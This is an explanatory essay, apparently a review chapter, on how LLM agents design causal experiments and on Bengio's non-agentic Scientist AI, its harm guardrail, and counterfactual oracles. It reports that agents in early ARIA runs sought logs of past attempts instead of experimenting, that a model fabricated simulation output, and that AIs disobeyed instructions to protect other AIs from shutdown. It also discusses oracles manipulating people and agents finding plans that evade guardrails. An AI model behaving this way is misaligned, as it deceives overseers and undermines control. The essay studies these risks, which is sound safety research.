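An agent can win a game by finding actions that work without learning exactly why they do, but causal experiments require more careful comparisons. Suppose fertiliser changes soil acidity, which changes crop yield. Adding fertiliser will change the yield, so an agent may conclude that fertiliser affects yield directly. To test this, it has to add fertiliser while holding acidity fixed. If the yield stays the same, fertiliser affects it only through acidity.

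In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models simulated problems of this kind. Each problem has an outcome and several variables with meaningless names, so the model can't rely on what it knows about crops. The model can use its budget to observe cases as they are, or use more of it to run an experiment that sets some variables to chosen values in two groups and compares the groups. It must then name the direct causes of the outcome and estimate their effects. The researchers ran 6,727 of these investigations, 3,802 with linear effects and 2,925 with nonlinear ones.

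In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ready-made data from experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed. It found exactly the right set of causes in 14 of 15 problems, compared with 9 of 15 when the experiments left the other variables free to respond. In another test, the model was shown which variables were direct causes and asked only to measure their effects. It did not run a controlled experiment in any of the 15 problems.

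Liu and colleagues also traced wrong answers to the first mistaken step. Experimental design accounted for 94.4 percent of the errors they could attribute in the linear problems and 84.5 percent in the nonlinear ones. The agent made these errors by never testing the variable, failing to hold the others fixed, or using too few cases.

The 94.4 percent figure counts only evidence from experiments, not the observations that agents had bought. In these problems every variable is visible, so an ordinary regression on the observations can separate direct causes from indirect ones. In an appendix to the paper, the researchers ran that regression on the agents' own data and counted the evidence as sufficient whenever it produced the right answer. By this measure, experimental design accounted for only 31.3 percent of errors. In 65 percent, the agent already had the evidence it needed but failed to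 draw the right answer from it.

This calculation credits the agents with a regression they never ran. But it shows that they could have avoided most of their errors either by running better experiments or by analysing their observations better. A simple program that only ran the regression found the exact causes in 296 of 300 trials, with a fifth of the default budget. Six language models with at least the default budget found them in 16 of 48. Most of the errors analysed came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the percentages reflect that model more than language models in general.

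The newer models varied widely in how much they experimented. When six of them worked on the same 15 problems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per problem and the other four ran at most one. Price was a poor guide to performance, since a model from the cheaper "Flash" line solved 93 percent of the problems, more than any of the larger "Pro" models in the comparison.

### Repairing a failing system

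*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a more practical task. The agent can run up to 15 experiments to work out why the output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has fallen. Of about 25 controls, a few act on the cause, while others relieve a symptom, do harm or have no effect. To pass, the agent must explain the cause well enough and propose a repair that achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement.

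GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed in less than 4 percent. The researchers could simulate the result of every experiment, so they could see how far each model got in its investigation. The table gives the percentage of systems in which a model reached each step in its first run.

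| Model | Tested a useful control on its own | Tested it in the right direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

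Weaker models often failed to isolate any control that mattered. The two GPT-6 models nearly always isolated one, but in about half of the systems they failed to find the right setting or the right combination. Agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95 percent of the time, so they rarely failed to recognise success. Results also varied between runs. In three attempts at the same systems, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 43, 22 and 31 percent of them.

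Agents did much better when the researchers told them what to find out. In a separate part of the study, each question specified the comparison to make, such as testing whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96 percent of these questions correctly with at least one of the agent designs the researchers tried.

### Predicting correctly for the wrong reasons

An agent can also give the right answer without understanding the system. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must predict the resonance frequency of an imaginary crystal. It starts with some recorded measurements, runs experiments on a second crystal that obeys the same hidden equations, and keeps a written hypothesis about which properties affect which. The researchers score both the prediction and the hypothesis.

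With six variables and only recorded measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92 percent of cases, but the causal links it inferred scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means finding every true link and no false ones. When it could combine observations with its own experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80 percent and its link score rose to 0.80. An agent that had only observed would therefore do better on a test of prediction, even though its causal links would be a less accurate guide to what would happen if someone changed the crystal.

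Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller GPT-5 mini the results of efficient experiments that it had not chosen. On problems with four variables, its prediction accuracy rose from 48 to 90 percent, but it recovered the causal links less well than when it ran its own experiments. The weaker recovery suggests that language models may benefit from choosing their own tests, a question Samiei and colleagues had left open. But the two conditions used different experiments, so the change could have come from the experiments themselves as well as from who chose them. Newer models have since overtaken both of these models.

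### From experiments to scientific laws

Scientific work repeats a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision, but in 2025 there was good reason to doubt that language models did the revising. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) gave models five rounds to find genes that strongly affect a cell when switched off. In each round, a model chose 128 genes and received the results. In some runs, the researchers secretly shuffled the results so that each gene was paired with another gene's result.

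Shuffling the results made almost no difference. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59 important genes with true results and 58 with shuffled ones. On another, it found 79 either way. It seems to have picked genes using what it had learned in training and ignored the experiments. In nine of ten comparisons with two smaller models, at least one of two standard statistical methods found more genes than the model did. All these models are long out of date, so we can no longer use the result to judge what leading agents can do. But shuffling the feedback is still a good way to check whether an agent that performs well is learning from its experiments.

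One way to get more useful results is to have a program choose the experiments instead of the language model. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), the language model proposes several rival explanations, and a program fits each one to the data. The program then picks an experiment for which the explanations' predictions differ most. Once one explanation holds up well, the program switches to experiments that determine its details.

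With GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, this system recovered the exact form of 67.6 percent of a set of altered physical laws, compared with 6.5 percent when the same model chose its own experiments. Across this and two other sets of tasks, in enzyme chemistry and gene networks, the best rival methods that chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match the system. Performance dropped substantially on all three sets when Kabra and colleagues removed the step that picks experiments by disagreement. The laboratories were simulated, though, and the experiments had none of the noise, breakdowns or mistakes of real ones.

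In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA tested newer models on laws they could not have read about. ARIA built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. Its system, Albert, divides the work among several copies of a language model. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to pursue, and a third operates the simulated instruments. They repeat this cycle for up to 24 hours.

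GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The scoring was lenient, because ARIA counted only the best of three attempts and did not penalise false rules. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA isolated each run from the others. Other models have since surpassed both.

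There are fewer results from physical laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best cut the cost by about 40 percent from the previous record. This shows that a language model can direct real equipment to a useful result, but it's unclear from this result how well the model chose its experiments, because that many mixtures could include a good one even if many were poor choices.

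### Choosing, updating or stopping?

Updating beliefs is now the smallest of the three problems, at least when agents are given the hypotheses and their consequences in advance. Filbry and colleagues tested this with eight imaginary proteins and six possible experiments. They told each model how the proteins differed and what each experiment measured, then compared its probabilities with the exact posterior. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent when it could reason step by step first.

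In a harder version, nobody could calculate the posterior by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a computer simulation, could not run one, and in one case made up the output. It assigned a probability of 85 percent to a protein whose correct probability was 26 percent. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its probability for every protein was within two percentage points of the correct value. Filbry and colleagues conclude that recent models may no longer need a scaffold like BED-LLM's to update their beliefs. But an agent in a real laboratory would first have to think of the hypotheses and estimate how likely each result would be under them.

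When agents stop too early, part of the problem is that they don't check their hypotheses against the evidence they have. In the crystal task, agents left about half of their experiments unused in both successful and failed runs. Failed runs differed in that the final hypothesis often contradicted data the agent had already collected. When Yang and colleagues added a step that compared the hypothesis with those data before the agent answered, correct predictions on four-variable problems rose from 48 to 60 percent.

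Agents' choice of experiments has been harder to improve. In Liu and colleagues' study, multiplying the budget by 125 raised the share of problems solved exactly from 17 to 78 percent. But even with the largest budget, the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15 percent of problems. It mostly used the extra budget to test more variables in the same flawed way. Limiting how much it could spend on each experiment did more to increase the use of controlled experiments, raising the share of problems with one from 22 to 73 percent and the share solved from 21 to 64 percent.

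Written instructions also helped. Three models that had never run controlled experiments began to do so when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and they then solved 87, 73 and 40 percent of the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all of them without the procedure. The other models were therefore weaker partly because they didn't think of the right kind of experiment, a problem that instructions can correct. Their remaining failures must have other causes, perhaps errors in carrying out the procedure or interpreting the results.

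An agent's memory can also limit its choices. In the repair task, agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41 to 56 percent.

Explicit Bayesian calculation works well when the list of hypotheses includes the true one. On the easy enzyme problems in Kabra and colleagues' study, a standard Bayesian method for choosing experiments recovered 78 percent of the laws, compared with 56 percent for their own system. On the hard problems, which went beyond textbook mechanisms, the Bayesian method recovered none and their system recovered 43 percent. The program can calculate which experiment best separates the hypotheses on its list, but the language model has to suggest any that are missing.

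Much simpler programs can rival the best agents. In the repair task, one program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested the most promising ones. It found a working repair in 51 percent of systems, compared with 53 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But no program or model reliably repaired systems whose fault had two independent causes. The best model succeeded in 6 percent of these cases, and agents rarely recommended a remedy for both causes.

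## How could a system that never acts still do science?

Most of the agents in those tests chose experiments and then ran them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants people to run the experiments instead. He and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in 2025, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. Scientist AI would explain data, give probabilities for statements and suggest experiments, but would have no goals for how the world turns out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that the system's central component, a non-agentic predictor, is unlikely to become dangerous.

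### Removing goals and limiting actions

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to it), and goals (preferences for some outcomes over others). A completely paralysed person may have knowledge and goals but can't act on the world. A system with knowledge and internet access but no goals would have no reason to use that access in one way rather than another.

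Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would do nothing except report probabilities. The researchers think that removing any one of intelligence, goals, or the ability to act would prevent most of the danger, but they restrict both goals and actions in case one barrier fails. The limit on actions is the weaker barrier because people act on what it reports, so most of the safety has to come from the absence of goals.

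In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain what it would mean for a predictor to have a preference. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities for a set of categories has no preference among them, but it does have one if its training counts one category twice as heavily as the others.

Today's language models can acquire goals in two ways. They first learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals. Developers then reward them for responses that people like or that complete a task, which favours any behaviour that earns the reward. Bengio worries about both. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he mentioned experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He said it is hard to see how this would earn a reward, but people do protect others like themselves.

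### Separating facts from claims

LawZero plans to avoid imitation by changing the training data. Software would label each item as either a fact or a communication act, which is a record that someone said something. Facts would include direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs that someone has run. Almost everything else would be a communication act, labeled with its source and date. For example, the data would contain a true record that the Flat Earth Society published the false claim "The Earth is flat" on its website in 2025, rather than the claim alone.

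For every such record, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it. Suppose a hiker writes that a bridge is out. Before reading this, the system puts the chance that the bridge is out at 5 percent. It also estimates that a hiker would write such a message 60 percent of the time if the bridge were out and 1 percent of the time if it were fine. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the bridge is out rises to 76 percent. Members of the Flat Earth Society would say that the Earth is flat whether or not it was, so a thousand pages of their writing would leave the probability of a flat Earth unchanged. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would become more likely to repeat the claim.

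The same labels are meant to stop the system from adopting goals it reads about. If a character in a story begs not to be switched off, the plea is evidence about the author and the genre. The system has to explain why someone wrote the passage and gets no credit for behaving like the character.

Bengio and colleagues specify what this labelling must achieve but give no finished method. They must also assume that the system will interpret factual questions correctly in subjects where it has seen almost no labelled facts. In history and psychology, nearly all the data would be claims. If the meaning of the "fact" label did not carry over from physics and mathematics, the system might answer a question about what happened by reporting what people usually say happened.

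### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

The predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true, which should be the posterior. For the machine with four objects, the posterior covered 12 hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are causal theories of anything that words, mathematics or computer code can describe. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable.

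Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. The network's training error is zero only if it gives the posterior probability for every question. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The network estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system uses those estimates to improve its answer.

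The predictor's network keeps no memory between questions, so it can't keep track of a long plan, as an agent following one must. But the scaffold, the ordinary code around the network, could save earlier answers and add them to the next question. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone who fed the system its own answers and new observations in this way could turn it into an agent.

The most important rule is consequence-invariant training, which never uses the effects of the system's deployed outputs as a training signal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. The player can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. This strategy would work if someone rewarded the player for accuracy after the match, but not if the reward depended only on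 matches already played.

The rule also forbids some ordinary engineering practices, such as releasing three versions of the predictor, waiting a month and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts. That might select a version whose forecasts had influenced events. The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers. In training, it treats an answer as an intervention and estimates what would happen if the system gave that answer, but it gets no reward for what actually happens.

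Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, using symmetry. Suppose a counter on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and any chance of moving right that the system predicts between 25 and 75 percent becomes the actual chance. The system could then steer the counter to +10 by predicting 75 percent whenever the counter is left of +10 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right, and all its predictions would be accurate.

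Nothing in this set-up distinguishes left from right, though, so a predictor without preferences should also work in mirror image. If it predicts a 75 percent chance of moving right at +5, it should predict a 75 percent chance of moving left at −5. The steering predictor fails this test because it pushes right in both places, but a predictor that steered the counter to zero would pass, since zero is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the researchers have not worked out. They require only that the training process respect the symmetries, because a half-trained network will make lopsided mistakes. They concede that even this is hard to check from a system's behavior.

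### Withholding dangerous answers

A predictor that doesn't care about outcomes will answer a question about poison as readily as one about rain. Scientist AI therefore has a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the harm that an answer could do. The designers first describe a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks for the probability of that event if the system gives the answer, p₁, and if it withholds it, p₀. It then calculates the increase in the log-odds:

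Δ = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, Δ would be about 3.7.

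When harm is rare, the change in log-odds, Δ, reflects how many times more likely the harm becomes. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to ten in a million has a Δ of 2.3, while one that raises it from 30 to 60 percent has a Δ of only 1.25. A threshold of 2 would block the first answer and release the second. To block the second as well, designers would need a much lower threshold or a separate limit on the probability.

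Small increases can also add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the system gives 50 answers, each raising the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the increases add, the total is 4.5, which raises a 1 percent chance of harm to 48 percent. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit for the whole period of use, but they leave open how to keep a series of acceptable answers within it. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may not be true for a doctor in an emergency.

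The same guardrail could check the actions of a separate AI agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts what the patch would do, and the system compares the forecast with limits set in advance. The system then lets the agent proceed, requests further checks or a person's approval, or blocks the patch and does something safer.

The guardrail can only block harm that the predictor foresees. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the system might recommend steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The system would then have helped create the kind of AI it was meant to replace, even without a goal of its own. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to recognise that the proposed agent was dangerous, perhaps before anyone had built one like it.

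### Designing experiments for people to run

The 2025 proposal includes a way to choose experiments by their expected information gain. A program called the generator suggests an experiment t. The system then draws a theory h at random according to the posterior, and draws a result e that the theory predicts. It scores the result by how much more probable it is under that theory than on average:

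log₂[P(e | h, t) / P(e | t)]

Over many draws, the average score equals the expected information gain. The average would again be 0.81 bits for object A alone on the four-object machine.

A second neural network learns to estimate this average from a description of the experiment. The generator can then train on those estimates without simulating every experiment many times. It learns to suggest more informative experiments more often. If the probabilities were exactly proportional to the information gain, it would suggest each pair of objects 8 percent of the time, each single object or group of three 6.5 percent of the time, and all four objects never. This gives people a varied list, which is useful if some of the experiments prove too expensive.

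The guardrail removes dangerous or unethical experiments, and people run or simulate the rest. Bengio and colleagues also want to exclude experiments that would get information by tampering with the system or its data sources. They need this precaution because the generator, unlike the predictor, seeks information, although it trains only on simulated results, never on real laboratory results.

The later overview by Fornasiere and colleagues describes a system that does even less to seek information. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. For example, if one theory gives a drug a 90 percent chance of working and the other gives it 10 percent, the system reports 50 percent. On this account, the desire to know more has to come from the people who use the system.

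In either version, the system can learn about causes without acting, as long as it gets accurate records of the right interventions. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data become steadily more informative about the true causes. Where that assumption fails, the predictor can only report uncertainty.

When people run an experiment that the system suggested, the result is a consequence of the system's output, so it can't affect the training run in progress. It can, however, be added to the data for a later run. The system can still learn from the results of its suggestions, but each time people must run the experiment and the system must go through a new training run.

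Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to add new documents to a question's context, once software has labelled them as facts or claims. An exact posterior is the same whether a result is in the training data or in the question, so a user could add a new result to the question and get an updated probability without waiting for retraining. However, a real network might make poorer use of a long list of results in a question than of results it had trained on.

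Running the experiments may cause a longer delay, which matters less if they can run at the same time. Ten experiments can reveal the causal relations among 1,000 variables, and a researcher can plan them all in advance. Finding a threshold among 1,000 blood samples also takes 10 diagnoses, but each depends on the one before. If the system has to submit its requests in two batches, it needs 62 diagnoses, and in a single batch it needs all 1,000. If people take a day to approve and run each batch, the search would either take longer or require more diagnoses.

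Approval also becomes less meaningful as the number of experiments grows. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for an automated laboratory in six rounds. A scientist could have approved each round but could hardly have thought about each mixture. Some critics expect less cautious developers to overtake those whose systems have to wait for people. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run simulations and execute code under rules that people can inspect. This would help most in fields such as mathematics and software, where experiments are digital.

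### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

A system trained this way might still end up with hidden goals. For example, a theory in the posterior could explain the data well but also contain an agent with plans of its own. The 2025 proposal argues that describing the agent would take extra bits, which would lower the theory's starting probability, and that planning would use computation needed for accurate predictions. The researchers say this threat needs more study.

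Another possibility is that the network itself develops a goal during training and gives false answers to pursue it. The 2026 paper has a theorem about this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. Training involves chance, for example in the network's random starting values, so the theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

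P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors' values are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within any band. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

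Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. Averaging over the bands gives the bound. The theorem is reassuring only if the product of the two numbers is small. If C_bad were a million in the same example, the bound would be 1, which holds for any share. The researchers acknowledge that neither number can be calculated in practice, so they argue informally that both are small.

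They illustrate the argument for a small R_shell with a guardrail that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that serious harm to 100 users would require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of them, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

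The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same network produces every answer. If one predictor in a thousand consistently failed to recognise emotional dependence, it could miss all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share would be close to one in a thousand. A predictor that failed to distinguish giving an answer from withholding it would always calculate a Δ of zero, so its guardrail would never block anything. Bengio and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and they require training to include enough questions about harm to penalise such flaws. They also concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affected the training error. Probably the most important open question about the bound is whether coordinated errors require a coordinating goal or only one shared mistake.

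The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if something it does reward were correlated with danger. The researchers suggest checking for this by testing whether measurements available during training predict which networks are dangerous. Another option is to search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none would not show that it is small, particularly because random networks almost never predict well, and the dangerous share matters most among those that do.

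The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt the bound. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it will be safe if the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This argument does not rely on C_bad, but it describes a limit that no real network reaches.

The theorem also does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, inputs designed to trick the system, rigged training data, or interactions between several predictors. It measures danger by the exact posterior's estimate of harm, so if the data contained no evidence that a new chemical was toxic, a predictor could count as safe even if people who relied on its answers were poisoned.

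### What LawZero has yet to build

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no tests of a trained predictor. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network and much the same text as today's leading models, so he doesn't expect it to cost much more to train. A full-size version would still need more computing power than LawZero can afford. Bengio hopes smaller models will persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for the full-size version.

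The first product would probably be a guardrail for existing agents. The 2025 plan was to build it by training an existing language model further. But such a model has already learned to imitate people, so the safety argument requires a network trained from scratch. Bengio accepts that the mathematics probably won't apply to an early version, but he thinks the guardrail would still improve on current monitors and give researchers more time. Good results from it would show that the approach is useful, but not that the bound is small.

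### Turning the predictor into an agent

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed turning Scientist AI into an agent among the ways people might misuse it. But safe agents were already a long-term aim, which Bengio mentioned in *Introducing LawZero*, his announcement of the organisation. In the 2026 interview, he called an agent the next step after the guardrail, because the world is demanding and building agents.

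The agent would choose its actions by querying the predictor. Suppose a user wants a stronger glue and will accept at most a 1 percent chance of harm. The predictor might give one plan an 80 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of harm, and another a 60 percent chance of success and a 0.1 percent chance of harm. The agent would choose the second plan. Its goal and its limit on harm would be explicit, so a person could read and change them.

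A capable agent might learn to get around its guardrail. Suppose the guardrail mistakes one harmful plan in a thousand for a safe one. That error rate may be acceptable for an agent that only occasionally proposes a harmful plan by accident. But an agent that searched through 10,000 harmful plans would find about ten that passed, and if those plans served its goal well, it would choose one of them.

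Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and estimate harm, and training both abilities together. Training would then keep the agent away from plans whose harm the network can't estimate reliably. The network would also output a range for each estimate. If the risk limit were 1 percent, the system would reject a plan with an estimated risk of 0.5 percent if the true risk could plausibly be as high as 8 percent.

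Sharing a network makes it less likely that one part will learn to fool the other, but both parts can then make the same mistake. If the network misclassified a solvent as harmless, it could choose a plan that used the solvent and then approve that plan with confidence. A guardrail trained separately might have caught the error.

Much of the original separation would disappear in such an agent. It could run its own experiments by acting on the world, observing what happened and choosing its next action, while the scaffold stored its goal and results. Inside the system, though, the predictor, which never trains on the effects of its answers, would remain separate from the explicit rules that turn its predictions into actions.

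Bengio says that the same kind of mathematics can guarantee the agent's safety, but the July paper excludes agents built on the predictor from its argument. It also warns against training the predictor on feedback from its own actions. Developers usually make agents more capable this way, by rewarding successful attempts. Doing so here would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that the design is supposed to remove.

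## Does a system that only answers questions stay separate from the world?

A predictor that never acts can still change events, because people act on its predictions. Suppose a system publishes the chance of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is 50 percent or lower, most people leave their savings where they are, and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If the forecast is higher, people panic and the chance is 90 percent. Forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent would both be exactly right, so the choice between them largely decides whether the bank has a run.

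A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note that it was already fundamental to economics and finance, while machine learning had treated the world as fixed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives examples such as stock forecasts that influence traders and climate forecasts that influence policy. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to change the outcome, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a disease to help prevent it.

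Rewarding accuracy does not settle which forecast to publish. If the forecast is q and the resulting chance of a run is p, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected error is 0.09 for both forecasts. If panic makes a run 99 percent likely instead of 90 percent, a forecast of 99 percent has an expected error of about 0.01, while a forecast of 10 percent still has 0.09. If developers rewarded the system for its accuracy after the event, it would learn to publish the forecast that causes the run, because a near-certain run is easier to predict.

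Developers who regularly retrain a system on recent results may not notice that it is doing this. In the original example, a system that starts with a forecast of 60 percent causes runs 90 percent of the time, so retraining moves its forecast to 90 percent. A system that starts at 40 percent ends up at 10. Both final forecasts are "performatively stable", meaning that further retraining does not change them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable forecast can be far from the best one when its effects are taken into account. They therefore minimise the "performative risk", the expected loss after the forecast has had its effect. In the 99 percent version, that would mean causing the run if the loss measured only forecasting error, and preventing it if the loss included depositors' savings. Either way, the system would be choosing its forecasts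 for their consequences, as an agent does.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle is extremely intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one answer it could give would persuade people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" is meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

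Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. S is a score, such as −(F − o)², that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating a reader can't increase the oracle's reward, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

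The oracle's answers are less accurate when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, whose profits rose if investors saw a good forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, publishing one changed its profit to 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned to predict 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread answers but not for the ones people read.

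An oracle with no reason to manipulate people can still do harm by accident. Suppose a bank would have a 60 percent chance of a run if nobody published a forecast. A counterfactual oracle gives 60 percent, people read it and panic, and the chance rises to 90 percent. For warnings, though, a prediction of what would happen without the forecast is often the right answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. If an oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse, the forecast is useful because engineers can repair the bridge and prevent the collapse.

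The oracle also learns only from questions whose answers are erased. If 1 percent of answers are erased, it learns from one question in a hundred, and people must do without those answers. They can't ask a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automated system must also be able to check the result. To ask whether a treatment works, people must be willing to test it even when they never see the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that erases answers only in the oracle's planning model, so people lose no real answers.

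Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that are probably safe, such as "yes" and "no". This makes it hard for the oracle to talk anyone into releasing it, but one word is still enough to start a bank run. They therefore advise against asking questions where naming an outcome could make it likely. Combining restricted oracles can also be dangerous. If five-bit messages are safe but a question needs a ten-bit answer, two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

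### Predicting the effects of a prediction

Some critics of Scientist AI complain that a forecaster which ignores its own influence will be less accurate. The complaint is fair against the counterfactual oracle, whose forecasts were too low for every company that had any profit to boost. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem because their predictor treats the published forecast as an intervention. It therefore answers two separate questions:

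P(run | do(forecast = 10%)) = 10%

P(run | do(forecast = 90%)) = 90%

"What is the chance of a run?" has two correct answers, but each of the other questions has only one. The scaffold then uses a rule that people can inspect to choose which forecast to publish. If the rule is to choose the safer forecast, the scaffold publishes 10 percent.

The system as a whole still steers events, but people can read and change the rule that determines how it does so. Few would object to a rule that protects a bank, but an election would be a harder case. If forecasting a win for either candidate made that win likely, whoever wrote the rule would have to favour one of them or publish nothing.

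Sometimes no forecast would be correct once published. Suppose the central bank steps in whenever the forecast chance of a bank run is above 50 percent, and that this cuts the actual chance from 90 percent to 10. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then publish the forecast that comes closest to being right. That forecast is 50 percent, which is wrong by 40 points, while 51 percent is wrong by 41. A rule that considered only accuracy would therefore choose 50 percent, even though 51 percent would make a run much less likely.

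The predictor also has to learn how its forecasts affect outcomes, and Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* why this is difficult. A forecast usually depends on the same facts that influence the outcome. If a system always forecasts a high risk of a run for banks with low reserves, no one can tell from its records whether the reserves or the forecasts caused the runs. Occasionally publishing a random forecast would separate the two effects, but a regulator is unlikely to allow that with real banks.

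### Oracles and tools

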